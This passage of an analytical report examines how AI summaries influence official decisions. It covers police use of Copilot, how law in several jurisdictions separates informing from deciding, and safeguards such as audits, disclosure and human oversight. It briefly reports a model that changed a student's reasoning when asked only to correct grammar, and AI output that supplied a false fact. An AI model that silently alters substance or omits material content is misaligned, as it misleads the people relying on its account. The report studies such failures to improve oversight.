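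Such errors also come to light only if somebody has a reason to examine the decision. The Home Secretary commissioned the inspection of West Midlands Police on 31 October 2025, and the Home Affairs Committee first wrote to the force on 4 November, both more than two weeks before *The Sunday Times* reported that the Dutch disputed the force's claims. The scrutiny began because the ban was highly controversial politically, and it led to the discovery of the false match. Perhaps nobody would have checked the same sentence in a report about an obscure fixture.

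Investigators may also know of cases that the public doesn't. The IOPC (2026) said in October that it was running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI and knew of other cases that police forces had handled themselves. It warned that some officers may break the rules unknowingly because their force has no clear policy on AI. Officers who worry about doing so have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, which would make further cases harder to find.

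Unlike the Birmingham affair, one of the IOPC's investigations began with a force's internal review, without anyone first having to spot an invented fact. In a separate statement, the IOPC (2026) said that Derbyshire Constabulary had referred a detective after reviewing how the officer used AI. The force had authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information. The detective allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions, and also entered sensitive data that the force's rules excluded. The investigation has not reached a conclusion on these allegations. If they are true, the detective used AI to interpret information, because assessing risk requires interpretation.

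Published cases are also almost all failures. If an AI summary had led West Midlands Police to notice the peaceful matches in Greece and Denmark, no committee would have held hearings about it. Case reports therefore can't show how often AI harms decisions, or whether it does so more often than human advisers do. They are more useful for showing that a particular kind of failure can happen and where somebody could have stopped it. In Birmingham, an officer could have looked up West Ham's results, the intelligence unit could have reviewed the report, and the SAG could have read the Dutch accounts.

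An inquiry with enough access can also find that an account is slanted. Cooke's inspectors had about 200 documents, 20 interviews and video recordings of two SAG meetings, and they compared the police version with official Dutch reports. They found that the force had overstated the fans' part in the disorder, as well as getting particular facts wrong. If Copilot had supplied only true incidents, all of them the fault of Maccabi supporters, the inspectors might still have found the imbalance, but they would have had much less reason to ask whether software had helped create it.

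## Where the law draws the line between informing and deciding

Inspectors and MPs examined Copilot's part in the Birmingham ban after the match. Legislators have to decide in advance which AI systems need safeguards. Many start by distinguishing systems that make decisions from those that only inform the person deciding, but they draw the line in very different places.

Suppose a benefits office uses software to condense a disability claimant's 120-page file of forms, letters and medical reports into two pages for the official deciding the claim. The software gives no score or recommendation. The claimant's physiotherapist wrote that he can walk 200 metres on a good day and has about two good days a week. The summary includes the 200 metres "on a good day" but leaves out how rare good days are, and the official refuses the claim. Every sentence in the summary is true, and the official alone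 makes the decision. Suppose, too, that a hospital uses similar software to condense patients' records for doctors.

### Medical software that a doctor can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided it meets four criteria:

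1. It isn't intended to analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. It isn't binding, and the statute behind it hasn't changed, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out.

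Two of the FDA's examples show how the fourth criterion works. Both programs produce the same kind of output and differ only in how well the doctor can check it. One ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It isn't a device, because the doctor gets the full studies and can see which of them best match her patient. The other ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but it is a device because it doesn't give the doctor the full studies or let her see which ones best match her patient.

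The 2026 guidance relaxed the FDA's position on single recommendations. The agency still considers that a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. The FDA could withdraw this enforcement policy without any change in the law.

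The FDA also changed how it treats time pressure. According to the National Law Review, it removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third criterion, and made urgency part of the fourth. One reference remained under the third criterion, possibly by oversight, according to the article. The correction of 29 January deleted a reference to time-critical decisions. Software for urgent decisions now fails mainly because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and test results can therefore avoid the device rules, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

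The FDA also considers automation bias when interpreting the fourth criterion. It reasons that people over-rely on software more when they have to act quickly, because they can't properly consider other information. That is sensible, but time and documentation don't remove every kind of influence. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor can sway even a judge who knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

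The hospital's summarising software would probably not be a device if doctors used it before routine appointments and could open the underlying records. The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among the functions that meet the third criterion. The same software would probably fail the fourth criterion in an emergency department, which would make it a device. It would also become a device if it analysed a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which the FDA counts as a pattern, but it could include a single laboratory result without becoming one. Neither the urgency of the setting nor the type of data measures how much a summary influences the doctor.

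The fourth criterion is also hard to apply to a summary, because a summary may contain no recommendation whose basis a doctor could review. The FDA wants the software to base its recommendations on inputs that don't omit material information, and to report missing data. But a summary can omit material information even when its inputs are complete, so a doctor would need to see which parts of the record the software had dropped.

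### A score that is already the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that include safeguards. Read literally, Article 22 doesn't apply to the refused benefit claim, because an official made the decision.

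In Case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information to the businesses that decided. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost every case where a consumer's score was too low.

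The judges' reasoning depended partly on who could explain the result. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the bank how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the bank wouldn't know. SCHUFA would know but wouldn't have to explain it. The court closed this gap by treating SCHUFA's scoring as a decision. The council leader who can't explain why her summary lacks the flood letter is in a similar position to the bank.

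It is unclear whether the ruling could extend to a summary. A credit score runs from bad to good, so a court can see whether banks follow it, but the claimant's two-page summary does not point to a particular outcome. His lawyer might argue that a line such as "no evidence of difficulty walking" works as an assessment, and that officials hardly ever look beyond it. But proving this would require evidence of how the office generally uses its summaries, which a single claimant is unlikely to have.

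Even a high rate of agreement between decisions and scores wouldn't prove that the scores influenced the decisions, as the randomised trial of the pretrial safety score showed. To determine whether a decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score, a court has to ask what she would have decided without it.

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that member states had dropped the change from a draft compromise. If that position survives negotiations with the European Parliament, the existing wording will stay.

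### Preparing a decision under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, including evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits. Companies that provide systems for these uses must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment can qualify for this exemption, unless they profile people by evaluating or predicting such things as their health or reliability.

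The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include an example almost identical to the benefit file, in which software summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides whether to grant healthcare benefits. The Commission places this use within Annex III but exempts the software because it only summarises and the handler "must review the relevant information in the reports before taking a decision".

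This example is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. The Commission says a system avoids material influence only if it has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of a decision. Leaving out how often the claimant has a good day could easily affect both. The Commission also considers labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" to be more than a narrow procedural task. Software that writes a two-page summary does something similar with everything in the file, then leaves out whatever it ranked lowest.

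The draft also warns that a provider can't exempt a system simply by requiring a human to be involved. Yet the handler's duty to review the reports is part of what exempts the summary. At a minute a page, reading the claimant's file would take two hours, so an official who decided six such claims a day would need twelve hours for reading alone. She might save time by reading only the "relevant information", but the summary will have influenced her idea of what is relevant. Opening the physiotherapist's report would probably show her how rare the good days are, but it wouldn't lead her to an important letter that the summary omits.

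In the Commission's other examples, a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age can be exempt, while one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk. Software that flags claims for possible fraud is high-risk even if a person investigates every flag, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. Software that decides who gets priority for home care is also high-risk, which would cover the ranking that harmed the woman whose daughter looked after her unpaid. A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting one product into a summariser and a ranker, because the Commission would assess them together.

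Annex III comes closest to treating interpretation as a risk in its entry on courts, which covers systems intended to help judges in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to a concrete case. If the claimant appealed and a judge used the same software on the same file, the provider could hardly deny that the software helped her interpret facts, although the provider could still claim an exemption under Article 6(3). The Act has no equivalent entry for ministers, councillors or company boards. Pramod's complaint that nobody designed the Act for systems that shape interpretation is therefore wrong about judges, but closer to the truth about most other decision-makers.

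Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and override their output. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly with systems "used to provide information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". The benefit summary fits that description, but Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. If the summary is exempt, it is not covered by a protection that lawmakers wrote with such systems in mind. The claimant also loses the right that Article 86 would otherwise give him to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

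None of this applies to benefit systems yet. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* notes that a recent amendment postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 and mid-2028. The new date for uses listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, and public authorities have until August 2030 to deal with systems already in use. The guidelines aren't final either. The European Commission's help page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still described them as a draft in early September, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) expected the Commission to adopt them by the end of the year.

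### Federal agencies in the United States and Canada

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025 (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025), requires American federal agencies to apply extra risk management to "high-impact" AI. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with legal or other significant effects on civil rights, access to government services, health, public safety and certain other interests. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that this single category replaced separate ones for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety.

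"Principal" is a demanding standard, though the article "a" allows a decision to have more than one principal basis. If the official reads only the summary, it is plainly a principal basis for her refusal. If she reads the whole file and uses the summary as a guide to its contents, it probably isn't. The same software could therefore be high-impact in a busy office but not in a quiet one, and its category could change within one office as a backlog builds up. The memorandum also lists purposes that are presumed to be high-impact, so an agency has to check its use against both the list and the definition.

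Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has a much lower threshold, covering any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". It applies to administrative decisions that federal departments make about their clients. Condensing a claimant's file assists the official's judgment in the ordinary sense of the words, so the benefit summary would probably count. The department would then have to complete an assessment that assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

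A broad definition achieves little if departments don't apply it, and the study that Das and colleagues cite found published assessments for very few Canadian tools. Some of the tools without one may not have required an assessment, so the study doesn't measure how often departments broke the rules.

### Colorado's exceptions for summaries

Colorado has gone into more detail about summaries than the other governments. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. An output does this if it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome, whether by ranking, recommending or "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". The law replaces an earlier Colorado act that used the phrase "substantial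 factor". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new wording may set a lower threshold.

The benefit summary could well count under that definition alone. But the legislature excluded any tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review" of what the law calls administrative processing. A separate exclusion covers summaries prepared for human review, as long as the system doesn't produce a score, recommendation, classification "or other inference that materially influences an outcome or a decision".

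The two exclusions could lead to different results. The claimant's lawyer could argue that leaving out how often the client has a good day reflects an inference about what matters. The software's vendor would rely on the other exclusion, which has no condition about inferences. The lawyer might reply that an official deciding a claim is doing more than reviewing "administrative processing", a phrase the law doesn't define. The attorney general can adopt rules on what "materially influence" means, including examples and objective indicators, and those rules could settle some of these questions.

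It is also unclear whether the law applies to the benefits office itself. The law covers decisions about eligibility for public benefits, but it imposes its duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", which describes a private contractor better than a government office.

If the law did apply, the claimant would receive a plain description of the software's role in the refusal. He could also ask for "meaningful human review" by a trained person who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output", although the office would have to provide it only where commercially reasonable. That reviewer would have good reason to read the physiotherapist's report. But the software is probably excluded, so the claimant can't count on any of this and would have to use whatever appeal the benefits system already offers.

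Patients in Colorado may have even less protection. The state's law exempts most healthcare providers from its main duties except in employment decisions, though they must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. If the FDA doesn't treat the hospital's summarising software as a device, the software could fall outside both the FDA's device rules and the main duties of the Colorado law.

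Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### The same summary under six tests

The table gives the most likely result under each test. Every row except the FDA's covers the disability claim, as if the benefits office were in the jurisdiction where that test applies.

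| Test | Key words | What matters most | Does it cover the summary? | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical software | "independently review the basis" | Whether the doctor can check | Probably not in routine care; probably yes in an emergency | Statute in force; guidance revised in January 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing"; "draws strongly" | Actual influence | Probably not, unless officials rely on it almost entirely | In force; amendment under negotiation |
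| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | "not materially influencing the outcome" | Intended purpose, then likely influence | No, under the draft guidelines, if the official must review the reports | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027; guidelines in draft |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | "a principal basis" | Actual influence | Yes if the official reads little else | Issued in April 2025 |
| Canada's directive | "assists or replaces the judgment" | The system's function | Probably yes | Applies to federal departments |
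| Colorado, SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | Actual influence, with exceptions by function | Probably not | Applies from January 2027 unless delayed |

Canada's test is probably the only one that covers the summary however the official uses it. The American memorandum and the SCHUFA ruling could cover it if the official stopped reading the files, but a claimant would find it hard to prove that she had. The AI Act and the Colorado law probably don't cover it, because lawmakers or regulators specifically considered summarising and judged it low-risk.

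The Commission and the Colorado legislature had reasons for these exceptions. Offices routinely use software to condense documents, and requiring a full assessment of every such tool would be expensive and would give regulators a lot of paperwork about harmless ones. A summary can also help a claimant if it brings out a letter that a tired official would have missed on page 97. But the exceptions depend more on the form of the output than on what it leaves out. If the software had scored the claimant 4 out of 10 for mobility, both bodies would have treated it with more suspicion, though the official might have found a bare score easier to question than two pages of accurate prose.

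### Ways around each test

A company can apply a test based on purpose before selling anything, which is an advantage. Under the AI Act, the provider defines the intended purpose and assesses for itself whether the exemption applies. A vendor could write in its manual that officials must read the medical reports, claim the exemption, and sell the software to an office that plainly has no time to read them. The Act partly addresses this, because an office that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. But a regulator would first have to discover what the office was doing. If an official pastes the file into a general chatbot, the chatbot may have no benefits-related purpose to assess.

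A test based on purpose can also cover tools that do little harm. The Commission places software that translates benefit applications within Annex III and then exempts it. The provider still has to document why the software qualifies for the exemption, which is a modest burden for a large company but a bigger one for a small charity.

Tests of actual influence come closer to the real concern but need evidence that offices rarely collect. Suppose officials would refuse 400 of 1,000 claims after reading the full files and 420 after reading summaries. The summaries changed at least 20 decisions, but they could have changed 120 if they led officials to refuse 70 claims they would otherwise have accepted and accept 50 they would otherwise have refused. An office that compared only the refusal rates would report a difference of two percentage points, and its lawyers would argue that the influence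 was trivial. To find the true number, the office would need to have the same claims decided once from the full files and once from the summaries.

An organisation can also disguise a score's influence. A bank that refuses every applicant with a low score could ask its staff to record two other reasons each time, and then deny drawing strongly on the score. The opposite problem arises when officials rely completely on a tool that deserves their trust, such as a calculator that works out the correct payment from a fixed formula. Relying on it less would make nobody safer. Colorado's legislature dealt with this by excluding calculators, databases and spell-checkers by name, which works for familiar tools but requires lawmakers to guess which new ones are harmless.

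The FDA's fourth criterion gives vendors a reason to show their sources, which the other tests mostly don't. Its weakness is that the statute refers to what the software is intended to enable, so a product with links to every record and a long technical explanation could meet the criterion even if no doctor ever opened them. The FDA seems aware of this danger, since it recommends putting the most important information first and avoiding overload. Trials of human oversight can test whether people who are able to check a system's output actually do so.

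This kind of test can also be too strict. A doctor in an emergency department has little time to review a summary's basis, so the software she uses there needs to meet the device rules. But she has even less time to read the patient's full record, and if those rules kept a good summary out of the department, she might decide knowing less. Keeping out software that nobody has tested could still be justified, but whether the doctor can check a summary isn't enough to decide that.

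### Decisions about a street or a crowd

These rules mostly protect an identifiable person, such as a patient, a borrower or a claimant. The council's closure of its shopping street affects thousands of people without deciding any individual's case. Article 22 wouldn't apply to it, and neither would the Colorado law or Canada's directive, even if the council were in Colorado or Canada. The Commission treats the list of uses in Annex III of the AI Act as exhaustive, and summarising a public consultation isn't on it, so the system that produced the themes wouldn't be high-risk, however strongly they influenced the vote.

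The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters raises the same difficulty. Britain is outside the EU, but even in a member state, an officer's use of Copilot to research a football crowd wouldn't obviously match any entry in Annex III. The entries on policing cover things like polygraphs, the reliability of evidence, and the risk that particular people will offend or become victims. They don't mention briefings about the risk posed by a group of fans.

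The American memorandum's definition is broader in this respect, covering effects on public safety and critical infrastructure as well as on individuals. A federal agency that planned flood defences from an AI summary might have to treat the summary as high-impact. The town's residents would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which a court can decide whether the council considered what the law required. A judge could decide that about the flood letter only if the council had kept the letter, the summary and some record of what the councillors read.

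## Proposed safeguards and whether they work

Some proposed safeguards require better record-keeping, so that whoever reviews a decision afterwards has better evidence. Supporters have mostly argued for these safeguards without testing them. Others try to make the decision-maker think harder before deciding. Researchers have tested several of these, with mixed results.

### Records that a court can check

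American courts usually review an agency's decision using the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons behind the decision. Officials can write down their reasons, but nobody can yet reliably read a language model's reasons from its internal calculations. Caputo therefore proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the record whenever an agency adopts an AI system it will rely on to make rules or decide cases.

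The agency would describe the system's role, how much discretion staff have and whether they exercise it. It would document the system's data, test results, attempts to make it fail and plans for monitoring it. It would also explain what anyone can reconstruct about a particular output, log changes to the system, name the responsible officials and list any limits the vendor places on inspection. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need extensive documentation, but one that sorts incoming mail would not.

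Caputo's second proposal addresses the possibility that an agency could do all this and then replace the model. If an update materially changed the system's outcomes, the factors behind them, its effects on particular groups or its basic design, the agency would have to revise the Dossier, give notice and explain what it expected to change. If the update in effect altered the rule the agency was applying, the agency would have to follow the normal procedure for amending a rule.

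A benefits office could check for a material change by comparing how many claims each version of its AI system approves. A consultation summary has no approval rate, so the council could instead run old consultations through both versions and compare which letters are reflected in the summaries. It would have to run each version several times, because even the same version can produce different themes from one run to the next.

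Under Caputo's third proposal, "deference to audit", judges would ask whether the agency had tested and documented its system to a set standard and obtained independent confirmation. If so, they would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw that the auditors had missed, but not by simply calling AI untrustworthy. Agencies would have their own audit units, with outside checks by bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central office would examine the systems with the greatest impact.

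This would spare judges from having to understand the software, and it would reward agencies for testing it. But the result depends on what auditors measure. If auditors left out rare themes, as Consult's developers did in one of their tests, a court might presume the council's summary was reasonable even if the system routinely dropped warnings raised by only one person.

Caputo accepts that the paperwork could make government slower without making it more accountable. He expects audits to become cheap compared with the systems they cover, because an agency can reuse one audit across many decisions. But if audit costs rise in step with the models' complexity, he writes, the Dossier becomes "another sediment layer" and his proposal fails.

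The Dossier mainly describes a system, but a scrutiny committee also needs to know what happened in a particular consultation. The software can record this by logging the exact instruction, the letters, the model version, the settings and the output. The committee could then ask the officer who typed "give the five main themes" why she chose five. The log costs little to keep, but it covers only tools that the council controls, not an officer's private chatbot.

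### Disclosure and a named person

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Accountability means that an institution names a specific person to answer for each decision a model contributes to. Transparency means that staff state where and how they used the model, giving more detail the more it affected the substance of the work rather than the wording. For example, an officer who had a model correct her spelling might add one line to her report, but if the model chose the themes, she would have to explain how it chose them.

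These rules are meant for cases in which nobody knows a model was involved or nobody will answer for its output. Fourie and colleagues argue for the principles but do not test whether these change behaviour. The distinction between wording and substance may also be hard to apply. In Abdulhai and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku reversed one of a student's reasons when asked only to correct the grammar. An officer who missed such a change would honestly disclose only help with wording, even though the model had changed the substance.

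Fourie and colleagues disclose their own use of a model, which helped them to collect and synthesise sources, critique the document, draft the summary table and edit the final version. They state that the argument is their own, that they verified all the facts and that they take responsibility. A reader can learn from this disclosure whom to question and where the model had the most scope to influence the document, but not which model they used or how much of its draft remains in the table.

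Disclosing AI use may not reduce the model's influence on readers, since warnings did not protect the participants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments. Some staff may also avoid disclosing it for fear of looking lazy.

Naming a responsible person helps only if that person can check the work. Fourie and colleagues say that accountability is possible only where control and rigour are already in place. Staff must be able to do the work without the model and must check its output against the original sources. A council that bought its system because it couldn't spare 133 hours to read the letters would struggle to fully meet either condition.

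### Links from the summary to the letters

Cho and colleagues suggest linking any interpretive output to the original data and giving a reason for what the system selected. A councillor who read that residents were worried about parking could click on the sentence, see the 300 letters behind it and read why the system had grouped them. This would depend on the vendor building the links and the councillor using them. Links mainly guard against claims that the letters don't support.

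*AI Watchdog* (2026) doesn't test such links, but it reviews research that suggests when they might help. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. Opening three letters takes much less effort than sorting 4,000 into themes, so links could help a councillor check a claim. They would help her less in judging whether "parking" was a good heading, because she would have to read many of the letters.

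An explanation can also make people more willing to accept a recommendation, even a wrong one, according to evidence cited in *AI Watchdog*. In the CV experiments by Cecil and colleagues, bad advice still did harm when the relevant words were highlighted. A councillor may see a theme as authoritative because it has 300 links beside it, without opening any of them.

A system's stated reason for a selection may not be the real one, so Caputo recommends testing it against the system's behaviour in similar cases. If the stated reason for grouping the clinic letters under parking is that they mention stopping a car, an officer could delete that detail from a few letters and see whether the label changes.

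Links from a summary can't lead to a letter that the summary omits, so the council could also list every letter with any themes the system gave it. If 180 letters had no theme, the same share as in Consult's evaluation, an officer could read them in six hours at two minutes each. She would find the flood warning if the system had given it no theme, but would miss it if the system had filed it under "traffic".

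### Thinking before seeing the output

Another safeguard is for councillors to write down what they need to know from the consultation before they see the summary. They could also read some of the letters first. Reading 20 randomly chosen letters would take each councillor 40 minutes, and if ten councillors did this, about eight would see at least one letter about the clinic before any system had labelled it. They would probably still miss the letter about flooding.

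A cognitive forcing function is psychologists' term for a step that makes people stop and reason. Doctors and pilots used such steps, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", long before language models. The best-known test with AI advice is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. According to later accounts, people relied less on wrong advice if they had to wait for it, request it or think first. But their overall performance was no better than with ordinary explanations, and they disliked the methods that worked best.

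Later trials are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites one in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three forcing methods tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations, and they were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. If that holds elsewhere, a compulsory pause may not help much with the people who most need prompting to think.

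A language model's output takes longer to judge than a single recommendation. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written drafts and the step-by-step plans behind them. Each person saw five drafts, three with planted errors. One group had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

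People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who imagined a changed step missed the most. These two groups differed from each other by a statistically significant amount, but neither differed significantly from the group that did no exercise. The abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore true only as a ranking of the groups.

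In the raw results, the people who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. But when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, that group became the least accurate, and its odds of a correct answer were less than half those of the group that did no exercise. The adjustment reversed the order of all four groups. It also made the drafts with errors look easier to judge than the correct ones, although people had done worse on them. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model was predicting wrong answers instead of right ones, and in that case the exercise clearly helped. Until someone settles this, the trial is weak evidence either way.

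Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people as they worked. Both exercises often led them to return to the source material and to steps of the plan that they had skipped. A council would want this behaviour, though the experiment didn't show that it led to better judgments. Participants rated the two exercises together as the most helpful, but that combination did not significantly improve accuracy.

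Forming a view before reading the summary can also backfire, as confirmation bias at West Midlands Police showed. A councillor who has written "I will vote for closure" may look for support for that view in the summary. Asking her to write questions instead, such as "Who would find it hard to reach the centre?", carries less of this risk, though no trial described here compared the two approaches.

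### Evidence for and against each reading

The computer scientist Tim Miller objects to systems that recommend an answer and then explain it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", which need not recommend anything. The system may suggest hypotheses or rule out unlikely ones. The user then chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the system provides evidence for and against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for skin cancer, showing what in an image supports or contradicts each possible diagnosis.

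The council could use the same approach. A councillor might ask whether the clinic letters raise a problem of disabled access and receive the letters for and against that reading. She could then test readings other than the system's own. She would still need to think of the question, and a system that ruled out unlikely hypotheses might rule out flooding because only one person had mentioned it.

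Two experiments on evaluative AI reached different results. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people made more accurate decisions with evaluative AI than with either recommendations or explanations alone. They also relied less on the AI, but were slightly more likely than people given recommendations to reject help they should have accepted.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He gave 375 people in Germany twenty facts about each of four individuals, such as age and education, and asked how likely each individual was to earn more than the median income. He scored the estimates with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the individual earned more than the median, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers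 50% scores 0.25.

| Help from the AI | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| All the evidence | 64 | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the table doesn't show that evaluative AI made people less accurate. The differences in time are more reliable. People with evaluative AI took about ten seconds (25%) longer than people with no help, with no significant gain in accuracy.

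In Kornowicz's experiment, only 57 of the 91 people with evaluative AI opened the evidence in every round. Le and colleagues' experiment showed some evidence automatically, which might explain part of the difference. But Kornowicz also showed one group all the evidence automatically, and that group did not do significantly better than people with no help. His AI was only a little more accurate than the unaided participants, so they had little to gain from it. The tasks in both experiments had right answers, unlike the choice between parking and disabled access.

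A devil's advocate, whether a person or a second model, would go further and argue against the first reading. This could have helped the safety group in Birmingham, which did little to challenge the police account. But under Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, competing persuaders may simply offer stories that fit the past too well. Councillors might also learn to skip a model's routine objections.

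A second model could instead check the first one's work. Caputo points out that an AI overseer could review every case, whereas people can review only a sample, so the realistic alternative to AI review is often no review at all. But the second check adds little if both models miss the same errors, as in the example of the five ministries.

Caputo would also require agencies to present credible alternatives, with the strongest arguments for each, when they use AI to explain their proposals to the public. An independent body would check samples for balance, and a court could overturn a decision if the agency had violated this requirement. The hard part is deciding which alternatives are credible.

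### Contracts that require neutrality

A government can also set conditions on the AI it buys. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against what he called "woke AI". He told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An agency that ends a contract because a vendor has broken these terms can charge the vendor for removing the model. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the principles.

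Such terms address a real danger, since one slanted model could influence many offices. Vendors are also better placed than users to find and remove a slant. The dispute is over who defines "neutral". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and critics reply that a government choosing which ideas count as dogma has already taken a side. Leaving the definition to vendors would instead give that choice to unelected companies.

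A buyer can avoid some of this argument by specifying a test. The council could take 100 letters that oppose the closure and write a version of each that supports it, keeping the length, tone and quality of argument the same. It could require the system to include points from both sets at similar rates. This would detect a slant for or against the closure, but a system could pass and still categorize every letter about the clinic as a letter about parking.

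Caputo recommends that agencies record the value choices in a system, such as how it weights different factors and which errors they will tolerate. The council might record that it preferred ten false alarms to one missed safety warning. Residents could object to that preference, and nobody would have to agree that it was neutral. He also recommends contract terms that let agencies audit a system and move their data to another vendor. If a vendor could refuse an audit, it could promise neutrality with little risk of being proved wrong.

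### Making oversight someone's job

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. An organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them the power to intervene. The paper's measure of success is whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, so having a person in the process isn't enough.

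The proposed framework has at least three layers. In the council's case, an officer would check each summary before councillors read it. Someone else would compare many summaries over time to find repeated omissions, and a compliance officer would check that everyone followed the law and the contract. The comparison over time matters most for slants that can't be seen in a single document. Finding an omission shared by many councils would require a body that could examine all of them.

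Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, notice the relevant signs, interpret them correctly and are able to act, and whether a useful action is available. These questions help locate a failure. An officer who sees only the summary can't notice the missing flood warning, however well trained she is. One who receives the 180 letters without a theme has the information but may not have the six hours needed to read them.

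The only evidence for the framework comes from applying its planning template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Using it for hiring showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore help find a gap in a plan, but no trial has yet shown that organisations using it make fewer errors.

Overseers may also lose the skills they need. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice, and that productivity targets reward them for accepting its output quickly. The council could preserve some skill by having an officer theme a small sample of letters herself in every consultation, but that would reduce the savings that justified buying the system.

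Managers can look for signs that oversight has become a formality. Caputo suggests checking whether officials approve recommendations faster than they could read them, and how often they override the system. An official who never overrides it may be approving recommendations without reviewing them, or the system may be giving good advice. A high override rate isn't proof of good oversight either, as the research on judges and risk scores showed.

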